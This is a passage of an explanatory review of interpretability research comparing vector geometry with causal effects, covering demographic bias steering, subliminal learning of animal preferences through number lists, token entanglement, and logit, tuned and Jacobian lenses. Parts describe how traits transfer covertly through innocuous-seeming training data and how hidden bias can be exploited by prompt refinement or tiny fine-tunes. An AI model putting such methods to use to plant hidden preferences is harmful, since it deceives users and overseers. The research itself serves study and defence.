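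The projection changed when users described themselves by gender, race or income. The changes did not always follow the usual stereotypes. In Gemma-2-9B, for example, the projection was high for low-income, Hispanic and Black users. The reading level of the models' answers varied with income but hardly at all with race or gender, so a test of the answers alone would have missed some of the internal differences.

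Next, Fuentes and Mueller steered along the direction while the models assessed 111 résumés for an IT job. The percentage of candidates that each model would hire changed as follows:

| Steering | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards expert | 74.6% | 78.4% | 98.9% |
| None | 49.6% | 78.4% | 95.3% |
| Towards novice | 24.8% | 52.7% | 41.2% |

The direction can influence hiring, but in Gemma-2-9B only steering towards "novice" changed the rate. A vector and its negative always have a cosine of −1, so the angle between them does not reveal this asymmetry. The experiment also does not show whether the shifts from mentioning race or gender are large enough to alter a decision.

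In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Gemma-3-12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that were identical except for the applicant's name, which was typical of either Black or White Americans. The model approved both groups equally often and with equal confidence. But the average difference between the paired activations grew with depth, reaching a length of about 1,200 near the last of the model's 48 layers.

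Tripathy and Buckmann then added multiples of this average difference to the activations. At the most sensitive layers, pushing applications with White names towards the average for Black names reversed nearly all the decisions, while pushing the other way had little effect. In Qwen2.5-14B, the asymmetry ran in the opposite direction. Steering had fairly little effect in Gemma's late layers, even though the difference between the groups was largest there. Difference vectors taken from those layers did reverse decisions when added at layer 24 instead. The size of the difference at a layer was therefore a poor guide to how much steering at that layer would change decisions.

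The steering experiments used multiples of the difference vector from 5 to 40. Changing the name on an application is also an intervention, but it shifts the activation by only one times that vector on average, and it had no detectable effect on approvals. The steering results therefore show what happens when the difference is amplified at least fivefold, not what the model does with ordinary applications. Tripathy and Buckmann see the hidden difference as a weakness that an attacker could exploit. They produced biased decisions by having another language model refine the prompt and by fine-tuning fewer than 6,000 parameters in a single layer, but bias produced in these ways need not depend on the same difference vector.

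## Token pairs: numbers that make a model name an animal

The bias studies compared whole sets of words, so a mismatch between two metrics could come from the choice of words. Token pairs allow a cleaner comparison between the cosine of two tokens' output vectors and how much one token changes the probability of the other. Several recent studies make this comparison with numbers and animals, a pairing that comes from a discovery about how models learn from each other.

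### A preference hidden in lists of numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They kept only the answers that contained nothing but numbers and trained a "student", a copy of the same original model, on them. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal more often, although it had never seen the instruction. They called this effect subliminal learning.

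Zur, Loftus and colleagues (2025), in *It's Owl in the Numbers*, proposed an explanation called token entanglement. A model has tens of thousands of tokens, but its final vector has only a few thousand entries, so the rows of the unembedding matrix cannot all be at right angles. Suppose that the instruction to love owls adds a multiple of the owl row to the final vector. The logit of a number n then changes by

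α (u_owl · u_n)

If the row for "087" points partly in the same direction as the row for "owl", the teacher outputs "087" slightly more often. The dot product is symmetric, so a student that learns to output "087" more often should also become more likely to output "owl".

The weak point is the assumption about what the instruction adds. Unless the unembedding rows for "owl" and "087" are parallel, some vector raises the logit of "owl" without changing that of "087". A model has too few dimensions to isolate "owl" from every other token at once, but this does not force a link between any particular pair.

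Zur and colleagues tested the idea on Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. They told it that it loved owls, asked for its favourite animal and looked for the number with the highest probability, which was 087. When they reversed the test and told the model that it loved 087, "owl" rose from a probability of 1% into the five most likely answers. Telling it that it loved 23 raised the probability of "cat" from 1% to 90%. This worked for 12 of 18 animals, compared with 7 for subliminal learning in the original study, and some animals were successes in both. The linked numbers were also unusually common in the number lists that had transferred the matching preference.

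These results show that numbers and animals can affect each other, but Zur and colleagues chose the numbers by their logits, not by the angles between output vectors, which could introduce selection effects. In *Was It Owl a Dream*, Rom (2026) looked at logit changes Zur and colleagues published for ten animals. For "peacock", the most affected numbers all rose by about 9, while for "octopus" even the most affected number fell by 0.06. A rise that all numbers share does not favour one number over another, and among a thousand numbers a few will always stand out. Rom's post describes one night's work on a small model, so it is weak evidence against entanglement, but the concern about selection is reasonable.

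Comparing models before and after instruction tuning (the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant) also gives evidence against a purely geometric explanation. Chauhan and Shah (2026), in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, found that in Llama-3.2-1B the link between numbers and owls, wolves, bears and several other animals appeared only after this training. But according to Velmurugan, the output geometry that identifies effective numbers was present both before and after it.

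### Four measures of the same link

Velmurugan measured both geometry and causal effect for the same animals and numbers in the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3.1. The study covers 18 animals and all 1,110 number tokens of one to three digits in Llama's vocabulary. The prompts follow those of Zur and colleagues. The weights never change, so the study measures the effects of a prompt on an already trained model.

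The first measure is behavioural. For each animal, Velmurugan correlated the log-probability of each number after the instruction to love the animal with the log-probability of the animal after the instruction to love the number. The second takes the cosine between the animal's and the number's output vectors and correlates it with the animal's log-probability after the number prompt. The third applies the logit lens at each layer, reads off the animal's score at the answer position, and correlates it across numbers with the final behaviour. The fourth uses activation patching. Velmurugan summarised the third and fourth by the average height of their curves over the depth of the model:

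| Measure | 8B | 70B | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal-to-number and number-to-animal scores | 0.109 | 0.085 | −0.024 (−0.056 to 0.009) |
| Output-vector cosine and behaviour | 0.188 | 0.108 | −0.080 (−0.127 to −0.035) |
| Logit-lens reading, over depth | 0.259 | 0.269 | +0.010 (−0.028 to 0.045) |
| Donor control, over depth | 0.254 | 0.540 | +0.286 (0.272 to 0.300) |

Cosine similarity was a weak predictor in both models. Its correlation was 0.188 in the smaller model, which accounts for about 3.5% of the variance, and 0.108 in the larger model, which accounts for about 1.2%. The correlation was lower in the larger model for 14 of the 18 animals.

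Part of the correlation was also not specific to the animal. Some numbers may raise the scores of animals in general, so Velmurugan subtracted the average correlation obtained with the other 17 animals' cosines. That left 0.155 in the 8B model and 0.046 in the 70B model. In the 70B model, an animal's cosine with a number predicted the number's effect on that animal only slightly better than the other animals' cosines did on average.

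### How the patching regression works

For the patching test, Velmurugan selected 256 three-digit numbers at random before seeing any results and grouped them into 128 pairs. For each pair, Velmurugan patched the vector at the answer position from one number's prompt into the other's, in both directions, at each of five depths.

The outcome z_a is the logit of animal a minus the average logit of the other animals. At each depth and for each animal, Velmurugan fitted

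z_a(patched) = constant + β z_a(donor) + γ z_a(recipient) + error

If the patched run follows the donor completely, β is 1 and γ is 0. If the patch has no effect, β is 0 and γ is 1. The averages over animals were:

| Depth of the patch | 8B: β, γ | 70B: β, γ |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.001, 0.998 | 0.007, 0.989 |
| 50% | 0.038, 0.943 | 0.773, 0.189 |
| 75% | 0.592, 0.435 | 0.938, 0.072 |
| About 90% | 0.780, 0.244 | 0.948, 0.061 |
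| About 97% | 0.974, 0.031 | 0.984, 0.020 |

Suppose "owl" scores 3 after the donor's number and 1 after the recipient's. If we ignore the constant, a patch halfway through the 8B model gives 0.038 × 3 + 0.943 × 1 = 1.06, which is almost the recipient's score. The same patch in the 70B model gives 2.51, which is most of the way to the donor's score.

An earlier version of the analysis subtracted the recipient's score instead of including it in the regression. It failed a check with shuffled donors because the subtraction put the same recipient score on both sides of the comparison, which could produce a relationship by itself. Velmurugan replaced this version before collecting any 70B data. In the final version, shuffling the donors gave coefficients near zero, and so did matching each animal's outcome with another animal's donor score. Copying a run's vector back into the same run changed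 nothing. When any one pair of numbers was left out, the difference between the models stayed between 0.285 and 0.288.

The two models have 32 and 80 layers, so at half depth 16 layers remain in one and 40 in the other. But even with eight layers left in both, β was much higher in the 70B model (0.948 against 0.592). The larger model therefore seems to determine the answer earlier relative to its depth, which the logit lens did not show.

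Velmurugan argues that if similarity between output vectors explained the whole link between numbers and animals, it should predict behaviour at least as well in the model where donor control is stronger. This argument is weaker than it looks, because donor control measures when the vector at the answer position begins to determine the answer, not how strongly a number affects an animal. That could happen early whether or not output vectors explained the answer. The low correlation between cosine similarity and behaviour is more direct evidence, but it comes from two models in one family, so it does not establish a trend with size.

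### A false link from numbers of different lengths

Llama stores a number such as 087 as one token, but the Qwen3 models split it into digits. The log-probability of the whole number is then a sum:

log p(0) + log p(8 after 0) + log p(7 after 08)

Velmurugan repeated the behavioural measure on Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. The correlations across the 1,000 three-digit strings were −0.050 and −0.048, so the positive correlation found in Llama did not appear.

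Mixing one-, two- and three-digit numbers made the result depend on the scoring rule. Summing over digits gave correlations of −0.098 and −0.162. Averaging over digits, a common way to compare texts of different lengths, gave +0.097 and +0.233. A made-up case shows how the sign can flip:

| Length of number | Total log-probability | Average per digit | Animal's log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
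| One digit | −3 | −3 | −5 |
| Three digits | −6 | −2 | −4 |

If every number of a given length has these scores, no number is linked to the animal more closely than others of that length. Across lengths, however, the animal's score correlates negatively with the total and positively with the average. Both correlations reflect only the difference between short and long numbers. When Velmurugan standardised both scores within each length, the correlations in the real data returned to −0.049 and −0.032.

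These results show that tests of token pairs across models should compare numbers of the same length. Because the Qwen models also differ from Llama in size and training, the results don't establish that splitting numbers into digits destroys the link.

### When output vectors predict what a student learns

The best evidence for geometry comes from training. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl (2026) trained a teacher model to favour one word, such as "seven" or "owl", whatever the prompt, then trained a student to match the teacher's next-token probabilities on random text. Madl left the favoured word out of the training loss, so nothing directly taught the student to produce it. Even so, the student's average probability for that word on neutral prompts rose from less than 0.01% to 51% in Pythia-410M and 62% in Qwen3.5-0.8B.

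In this set-up, unlike with number lists, the loss leaves out only the exact word and keeps its close relatives, so a student can learn "seven" from "eight" and "nine", or "owl" from "eagle". Access to the teacher's full probabilities matters less. When the student saw only the teacher's most likely token at each position, the favoured word still reached 51%, compared with 55% in the matching test with full probabilities.

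Output geometry should matter here because each token's logit is the dot product of its row and the final vector. For example, suppose "eight" has the row (1, 0) and "seven" has the row (0.8, 0.6). If training moves the final vector by (2, 0) to make "eight" more likely, the logit of "eight" rises by 2 and that of "seven" by 1.6. Removing the component of the "seven" row that lies along the "eight" row leaves (0, 0.6), and the same training then doesn't change the logit of "seven".

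Madl made this edit in Pythia, removing from the target's row everything it shared with its nearest neighbours. The probability of the masked word fell from about 50% to below 0.1%. The model could still learn the word when training included it directly, and its predictions on ordinary text did not get worse. Removing the same number of random directions had no effect.

The edit also shortens the target's row, which could make the word less likely for reasons unrelated to its neighbours. Two further experiments avoid this problem by changing the training signal instead of the row. In the first, Madl also left the target's neighbours out of the loss. The word's probability fell from 49% to 33%, 21% and 3% when the 5, 20 and 100 nearest neighbours were left out, but stayed at 49% when the same number of random words of similar frequency were left out instead. The second experiment had no biased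 teacher. Madl moved 40% of the probability in the training targets onto the neighbours, and the target word's probability rose to 13%. Moving the same amount onto random words left it at 0.02% or less.

Geometry also predicted the effect. Because the target was absent from the loss, its output row had no influence on how the student's internal layers changed, so Madl could train one student and then try 27 different rows for the target, each with a cosine to the neighbours' average computed beforehand. The rank correlation between this cosine and the rise in the target's logit was 0.73, and 0.62 in a model with 6.9 billion parameters. Rows with no similarity to the neighbours produced no transfer. The cosine failed to predict the target's probability when its row was almost identical to the neighbours' rows, because the target's logit rose but the neighbours outcompeted it in the softmax.

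The neighbourhoods were fairly stable across training runs, which answers part of the earlier worry that cosines are accidents of one model. Between Pythia-410M and a version trained separately on a cleaned copy of the data, a word's 40 nearest neighbours had an average overlap of 0.66 (shared neighbours divided by all distinct ones), or about 32 words in common.

These experiments are strong evidence for the role of output geometry when the training signal contains the target's neighbours, but they do not explain how number lists teach a model to prefer owls. Madl's closest test installed a preference for a digit and trained students on number sequences without that digit. The digit's probability rose from 0.015% to 1.7%, and the edit to the output row removed the effect. But 36 of the 40 nearest neighbours of such a digit were numbers, and a list of numbers contains no such neighbours for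 "owl". Madl does not present entanglement as the main route in this setting.

Output geometry doesn't explain more complex behaviour either. Madl also trained a version of Gemma-3 to agree with false claims, leaving words of agreement and correction out of the loss. The student acquired 63% of the teacher's effect, and still acquired 59% when those words' neighbours were also left out. Combining a student's internal layers with the original output matrix preserved the behaviour in full, while combining the original layers with a student's output matrix produced almost none of it.

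### Do number lists work through entangled tokens?

When a number is in the prompt, attention can carry information from it to the model's choice of animal. After subliminal training, the question about animals contains no number, so any effect must come from changed weights. A number that is good at making the model name an animal when it is in the prompt could therefore contribute little in training.

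Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, tested whether students need the entangled numbers to acquire a teacher's preference. The preference still transferred when students trained only on tokens that were not entangled, according to Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. Schrodi and colleagues traced the signal to divergence tokens, the rare positions where teachers with different preferences would write different next tokens. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that leaving these tokens out of training eliminated the effect.

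So entangled tokens are not necessary, but they may still help. To remove unlikely numbers from the lists, Zur and colleagues let the teacher write only tokens with a probability of at least 5%. The success rate for owls in GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, fell from 60% to about 28%. Divergence tokens show where the signal is, but they don't explain why loving owls should favour one number over another. The two ideas can both be true. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* (2026) studies a bias towards particular answer letters in Qwen2.5-7B. Output geometry predicted which letters transferred most strongly, and leaving out divergence tokens cut the shift fourfold, to within noise.

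If entanglement worked mainly by making some numbers more common, the order of the numbers should hardly matter. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this by drawing each number independently, with the same frequencies as the first numbers in the teacher's lists. These artificial lists kept 40–92% of the transfer in three versions of Pythia-160M but only 5–36% in four billion-parameter OLMo models. In larger instruction-tuned models, Cloud et al. and Schrodi et al. had found that shuffling the numbers across lists sharply reduced transfer. Frequencies therefore seem to account for much of the transfer in some small models and less in others. Even where they account for most of it, output vectors may not be the reason.

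Velmurugan compared the frozen-model measures with student-training results that Blank and colleagues had released for 16 animals. The measure based on output vectors had a rank correlation of 0.56 with transfer, which was suggestive but did not pass the threshold set in advance. Donor control had a correlation of only 0.11. An intervention can predict worse than a static measure if it tests something other than the effect in question, and donor control tested the timing of an answer, which has no obvious bearing on what a student learns. Steering was a more relevant intervention, and how well an animal's steering vector worked in the original model had a correlation of 0.77 with transfer. Blank and colleagues argue that the instruction to love an animal acts much like adding such a vector, and that the student learns a similar one.

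### The dispute over low-rank training

Most of the experiments on number lists used LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights W₀ and learns a small correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r) BA

The matrices B and A are narrow, so the correction can use at most r directions, where r is the rank. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks, such as 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. They concluded that subliminal learning was an artifact of LoRA. Blank and colleagues also found subliminal learning only under low-rank training.

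Later experiments contradict that conclusion. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) point out that Nief and colleagues used one learning rate for every rank, although low ranks need a much higher one. With the rate tuned for each rank, the peak disappeared and the lowest ranks transferred the preference most strongly. With 25,800 number lists, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student under full training, in which all the weights can change. With 500,000 different lists, full training also transferred the preference strongly. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) got strong transfer under full training with only 10,000 lists by steering the teacher with a vector instead of a prompt. Tang and colleagues also saw transfer under full training in Pythia-160M.

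The effect therefore doesn't require LoRA, though LoRA makes it much easier to produce with little data. All the students in Feng and colleagues' cat experiments started with the same output vectors, so the initial cosine between "cat" and a given number was the same whether the student ended up naming cats 3% or 87% of the time.

Another of Nief and colleagues' findings doesn't depend on the dispute over rank. They trained a Qwen student on lists from a wolf-loving teacher, under a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that called the model ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers when tested with the same system prompt, 13% with no system prompt, and 0.9% with Qwen's usual one. All three tests used the same weights, so the cosines between output vectors were also the same.

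## Reading a vector as words, and testing the reading

The logit lens is popular because it needs no training and turns any internal vector into a ranked list of words. That list may not match what the model is about to write, though it is easily read that way. *PatchLens* (2026) warns that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information they rely on may never rank near the top. In Velmurugan's experiments, the logit lens did not show how much earlier the choice of animal was settled in the larger model.

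### What the logit lens leaves out

One can split the final vector into two terms:

h_L = h_ℓ + (the sum of what the later layers add)

The logit lens ignores the second term. This usually does little harm near the output, where few additions remain, but it matters more at earlier layers because the later layers compute their additions from h_ℓ. Adding a vector v at layer ℓ changes the first term by v. Ignoring normalisation, the dot products of v with the unembedding rows give its direct effect on the logits. Adding v also changes the second term, and this indirect effect can be larger than the direct one or have the opposite sign.

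Suppose the later layers of the Paris–Rome model always reverse the sign of the second entry. The logit lens reads (10, 0.5) as Paris, but the final vector is (10, −0.5) and the model answers Rome. The reading is wrong because the lens decodes the earlier vector as if early and late layers used the same coordinates.

Real layers sometimes remove what the previous layer added. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* measured how a layer responds to a change in the previous layer's contribution. An eigenvalue of −1 in the symmetrised Jacobian means that the second layer removes exactly as much as the first added. In one pair of neighbouring layers, nearly three quarters of the 4,096 eigenvalues were negative, and the strongest were near −1. In other pairs, the second layer hardly responded to the first. A lens applied between two layers that cancel in this way would pick up content that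 the second is about to erase.

A vector can also act indirectly through attention. After "The capital of France is", a vector could raise the score of "Paris" by making the last position attend more strongly to "France", even if the vector is at right angles to the "Paris" row. A vector at the word "France" can also affect the answer two positions later, but the logit lens applied there gives only the prediction for the next word.

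The tuned lens corrects for the change of coordinates. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) introduced it after finding that the logit lens gave no plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo. The method trains a matrix and a constant vector for each layer so that the reading matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. The tuned lens predicted text much better than the logit lens, and the features that most influenced its readings also influenced the model itself. However, training it to match the output rewards any useful correlation, so if an early layer contains only clues to the answer, the tuned lens can learn to guess the answer before the model has computed it.

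### Neurons that act through normalisation

No later layer can transform what the final layer adds, so the logit lens should work best there. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies final-layer neurons, called entropy neurons, for which it still fails. Each neuron, a single unit of an MLP, adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. The vectors of entropy neurons are unusually long but hardly change the differences between logits. Weight decay would probably have shortened these vectors if they had no effect.

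Entropy neurons work through the final normalisation, which divides the vector by a measure of its size. A version of the Paris–Rome model with a third entry shows how. Let the unembedding rows be (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0), and let the normalisation divide by length:

| Vector before normalisation | After normalisation | Paris logit minus Rome logit | Probability of Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4, 0) | (0.60, 0.80, 0) | 1.60 | 83% |
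| (3, 4, 12) | (0.23, 0.31, 0.92) | 0.62 | 65% |

The neuron adds (0, 0, 12), which has a cosine of 0 with both rows. But it lengthens the vector, so normalisation shrinks the other two entries and the model becomes less certain.

About a dozen of GPT-2 Small's 768 directions have almost no effect on any logit, and the entropy neurons write almost exclusively to these. To test the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues set one neuron at a time to its average activation and measured how much the prediction error changed. They then repeated the measurement with the normalisation's divisor held at its original value, which leaves only the direct effect. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the total and direct effects did not differ significantly. For six entropy neurons, the direct effect was much smaller than the total.

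They also found entropy neurons in other models, including LLaMA-2-7B and Gemma-2B. When a text repeats itself, these neurons make the model less confident that the repetition will continue, which limits the loss if it stops. They rarely change which token the model ranks as most likely. A reading that leaves them out can therefore still predict the right token, but with the wrong probability.

### Should an operation look like an answer?

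Steering vectors pose a harder problem, because researchers usually add them many layers before the output. Nadaf studied function vectors, which come from prompts that demonstrate a task. Adding one to a model's activations makes the model perform the task without examples. Nadaf tested 12 tasks, including giving antonyms, naming capitals, forming plurals and reversing the letters of a word, on six models: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B.

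Every task had eight prompt templates, such as "The opposite of {X} is" and "antonym({X}) =". Nadaf extracted a vector from each template and tested it on that template and on the other seven. This gave 56 ordered pairs of different templates per task, 672 per model and 4,032 in total. The accuracies are for the best layer and steering strength, so they measure a vector's performance after tuning.

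Steering had an average accuracy across templates of 85–100% for plurals, 82–98% for past tenses and 80–91% for translation from English to Spanish. It mostly failed at reversing words and at rewriting a sentence with the opposite sentiment. Most vectors that worked on their own template also worked on others. In base Llama, for example, antonym vectors had an accuracy of 73.8% on their own template and 74.4% on the rest.

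Cosine similarity between the vectors from two templates barely predicted whether one template's vector would work on the other's prompts. The task alone explained 40–59% of the variance in transfer accuracy, and adding cosine similarity raised this by at most 1.1 percentage points. The overall correlation between cosine similarity and transfer ranged from −0.20 to 0.13 across models. An earlier study of three tasks had reported −0.57, but steering had barely worked on two of them. How well a vector worked on its own template predicted transfer much better, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.93.

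Cosine's contribution is small partly because it is averaged over tasks that behave differently. Cosine and transfer had a correlation of 0.59 for naming an object's colour in instruction-tuned Mistral. The correlation was −0.51 for hypernyms (such as "animal" for "dog") in base Llama, but steering hardly worked there. So cosine may be informative for some combinations of task and model, but one would have to measure transfer to know which.

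Nadaf had expected the logit lens to explain why steering failed, by showing whether the model held the answer internally. The lens counted as successful if the correct token was among its top ten in more than 10% of examples at some layer, and steering if its accuracy was above 10%. The numbers of tasks were:

| Model | Both succeeded | Steering only | Lens only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
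| Gemma, base | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma, instruction-tuned | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama, base | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama, instruction-tuned | 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral, base | 9 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Mistral, instruction-tuned | 8 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 58 | 10 | 3 | 1 |

In most cases both methods succeeded. When only one did, it was usually steering (ten cases, against three for the lens). The gap could be very wide. In base Llama, steering with the best template named the right capital 88% of the time, while the lens had a top-ten accuracy of 5.6% at its best layer. Nadaf writes that steering beat the lens for every task on every model, but the three lens-only cases contradict this. One of the ten steering-only cases is marginal, because hypernym steering in base Llama averaged only 8.5% accuracy over the eight templates.

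Nadaf applied the logit lens to the model without steering, which makes the comparison less surprising. At the last layer, the lens gives the model's own output, and unsteered base Llama named the capital only 8% of the time, so there was often no answer for the lens to decode. Much of the gap therefore comes from the effect of steering rather than a failure of the lens.

Readings taken after steering are more relevant. In instruction-tuned Mistral, steering raised the lens's accuracy for object colours from 1.2% to 91.8% on one template, but in base Llama its accuracy for capitals never exceeded 7.8%. Nadaf suggests that the vectors write the answer into the residual stream in Mistral, whereas in Llama and Gemma they redirect attention or switch parts of the MLPs on and off.

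But a change in attention cannot explain why the lens still fails at the last layer. If a steered model is about to write "Paris", the last-layer reading must put "Paris" near the top. A simpler explanation is that the two tests were scored differently. Steering counted as correct if the answer appeared anywhere in a short continuation, usually five tokens, while the lens reading counted only if it identified the answer's first token as the next token. A continuation such as "the city of Paris" would pass the steering test and could fail the lens test. The two mechanisms may still exist, but showing that they do would require scoring both tests the same way and, as Nadaf proposes, intervening on individual attention heads.

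Nadaf also applied the logit lens to the function vectors themselves. Even for vectors with more than 90% accuracy, the top 50 tokens were mostly meaningless fragments such as "deo" and "aday", and almost none were correct answers to any question in the task. Nadaf concludes that the vectors encode instructions rather than answers.

There is little reason to expect a vector's top tokens to be answers, because the direct effect of v on token t is u_t · v, which is the same for every prompt. A plural vector has to produce "cats" after "cat" and "dogs" after "dog", so a fixed push towards either word would be wrong for the other prompt. The rest of the model must combine the vector with the word in the prompt. A vector for capitals might still favour city names in general, just as about 82% of the top tokens for the "give the first letter" vector were single characters. However, steering often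 worked best at layers 2 to 8, where the logit lens is least reliable, so the lens could fail to show even a general preference.

An incoherent list of words is therefore a poor reason to discard a steering vector. It is also weak evidence that no linear reading could reveal what the vector does, because Nadaf left testing the tuned lens to future work. Patching activations between runs steered with vectors from different templates fully restored accuracy for plurals, past tenses and first letters in four or five of the six models, but it restored nothing for English to Spanish in three models, although steering worked well in those cases.

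### Using a lens to edit

One can also run a lens in reverse, by choosing a word and calculating how to change the vector so that the lens reads it. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, used this to compare the logit lens, the tuned lens, sparse autoencoders, linear probes and steering vectors by the success of the edits they produce. For the logit lens, they raised the chosen token's score above all others and mapped the scores back with a pseudoinverse, the nearest thing to an inverse for a matrix that is not square. If U is the unembedding matrix, raising the score of token t moves the vector along

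(UᵀU)⁻¹ u_t

provided that the pseudoinverse keeps every direction. This is close to the Σ⁻¹g that Park and colleagues derived from their causal inner product, so the experiment also tests a static recipe for steering.

Bhalla and colleagues tried to insert ten topics, such as coffee, yoga and San Francisco, into answers to 210 open-ended prompts, and counted an edit as successful if the word appeared in the text. In GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, the two lenses generally had the highest success rates for edits of the same relative size. An exception was a dictionary trained with labelled examples, available only for Gemma. When edits were mild enough to keep the text about as coherent as usual, the lenses succeeded about 50% to 60% of the time. The probes needed much larger edits to insert the word, even though they had classified every training and test example correctly.

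This is a clear success for output geometry, but the test favoured these edits because it rewarded the appearance of a particular word, and the edits directly raise a particular word's score. The logit lens could not be used to make a model write in French, because no single token stands for the language. The autoencoders were also at a disadvantage because their features were often mislabelled. For example, a feature labelled as coffee sometimes responded to beans. At a similar success rate, prompting the model to mention the topic gave more coherent text than any of the edits.

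Edits from sparse autoencoders were nearly at right angles to those from the lenses even when both inserted the word, so the cosine between them would not have revealed their shared effect. Bhalla and colleagues suspect that the directions differ because autoencoder features mostly represent words that have already appeared, while the lenses represent words to come.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, estimates indirect effects instead of ignoring them. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, take the derivative of the final residual stream at position j with respect to the stream at layer ℓ and an earlier or equal position i. They then average over positions and over 1,000 passages of text:

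J_ℓ = E[∂h_(L,j) / ∂h_(ℓ,i)], with j ≥ i

(The J used for small steering steps ended at the logits, whereas J_ℓ ends at the final residual stream.) The scores for a vector h are

z = U N(J_ℓ h)

Setting J_ℓ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens. In the Paris–Rome model whose later layers reverse the second entry, J_ℓ is diag(1, −1), so the J-lens turns (10, 0.5) into (10, −0.5) and correctly gives Rome. Each token has a J-lens vector, u_tᵀJ_ℓ, which is the direction at layer ℓ that most efficiently raises the token's score on average, at the current position or later in the text.

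Gurnee and colleagues tested these vectors on Anthropic's Claude models with prompts that require an unspoken step, such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The J-lens gave "spider" at intermediate layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. They then exchanged "spider" for "ant". If V has the two tokens' J-lens vectors as columns and V⁺ is its pseudoinverse, the amounts of the two in h are c = V⁺h. Swapping the two entries of c to get c′ gives

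h′ = h + V(c′ − c)

which leaves everything outside the plane of the two vectors unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

On 50 such prompts with randomly chosen replacements, the swap produced the new correct answer 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the unspoken concepts took effect about 17% of the model's depth earlier than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model used the concept before it had computed the answer. This makes it less likely that the swap worked only because the "spider" vector contains some of the vector for "8".

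A stricter test applied the same swap to prompts that use a concept in different ways. For example, replacing France with China should change the capital, the language and the continent. Across countries, months, animals and numbers, the new answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the swap was twice as strong. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers. They also tended to fail when the original concept's J-lens vector had a low cosine with the residual stream before the swap, so in this case a static measure helped predict whether an intervention would work.

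The J-lens also did better than the other lenses in causal tests. Ablating its vector for the unspoken concept changed the output about twice as much, in KL divergence, as ablating the logit-lens or tuned-lens vector. Swaps along J-lens vectors changed the answer substantially more often in all three models. Still, Gurnee and colleagues call the logit lens very useful in practice, and its readings of two-hop prompts were only modestly worse. The tuned lens tended to skip ahead to the final answer and gave them nothing the other two did not.

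Lenses with similar vectors often gave different readings. Between about 38% and 58% of the way through the model, the average cosine between a token's J-lens and logit-lens vectors rose from near 0 to about 0.7, but the two lenses still rarely agreed on the top word. In the first third of the model, the logit-lens and tuned-lens vectors had a cosine of about 0.9, but their top words almost never matched. Nearly all of that disagreement came from the tuned lens's constant term, which the cosine leaves out.

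Part of a vector can have a high cosine with the whole but little of its causal effect. Gurnee and colleagues built a vector for each concept from the model's activations when it was asked to talk about that concept, then separated out the part that a few J-lens vectors could reproduce. That part had 6–7% of the vector's variance. If the two parts are at right angles, its cosine with the full vector is about 0.25, and the remainder's is about 0.97. They then asked the model to think of an item from some category and name it, and used each part to swap the item for another, scaling all changes to the same size. The new item reached the top five outputs in 59% of trials with the small part and 5% with the remainder, compared with 88% for the J-lens vectors themselves.

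A correct reading can still be irrelevant to the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in a particular language, such as Spanish, and swapped the vectors for "Spanish" and "French". The swap changed the model's answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. The J-lens gave the name of the language about equally often in both tasks. A reading can also omit information that controls behaviour. In another test, the model broke lines at the right width although the lens gave no numbers.

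### How well the J-lens holds up elsewhere

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, an outside review commissioned by Anthropic, includes a partial replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. The results for multilingual prompts and misspelled words replicated, but those for poetry and arithmetic did not, possibly because of experimental errors or the weaker model. In the two-hop questions, swapping the final answers' vectors worked better than swapping the unspoken concepts' vectors. The questions may have been too easy, because they used pairs like France and Paris that are already linearly related, but the test could not show that the unspoken concept mattered on this model.

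The review also attributes most of the J-lens's measured advantage to including effects on later positions. Versions that count only the effect on the current position did just slightly better than the logit lens in the quantitative tests. In those tests, correcting the logit lens's coordinates therefore helped less than looking beyond the next word. The tests may understate the value of correcting the coordinates in earlier layers, because an unspoken concept often remains readable in later layers, where the logit lens works well.

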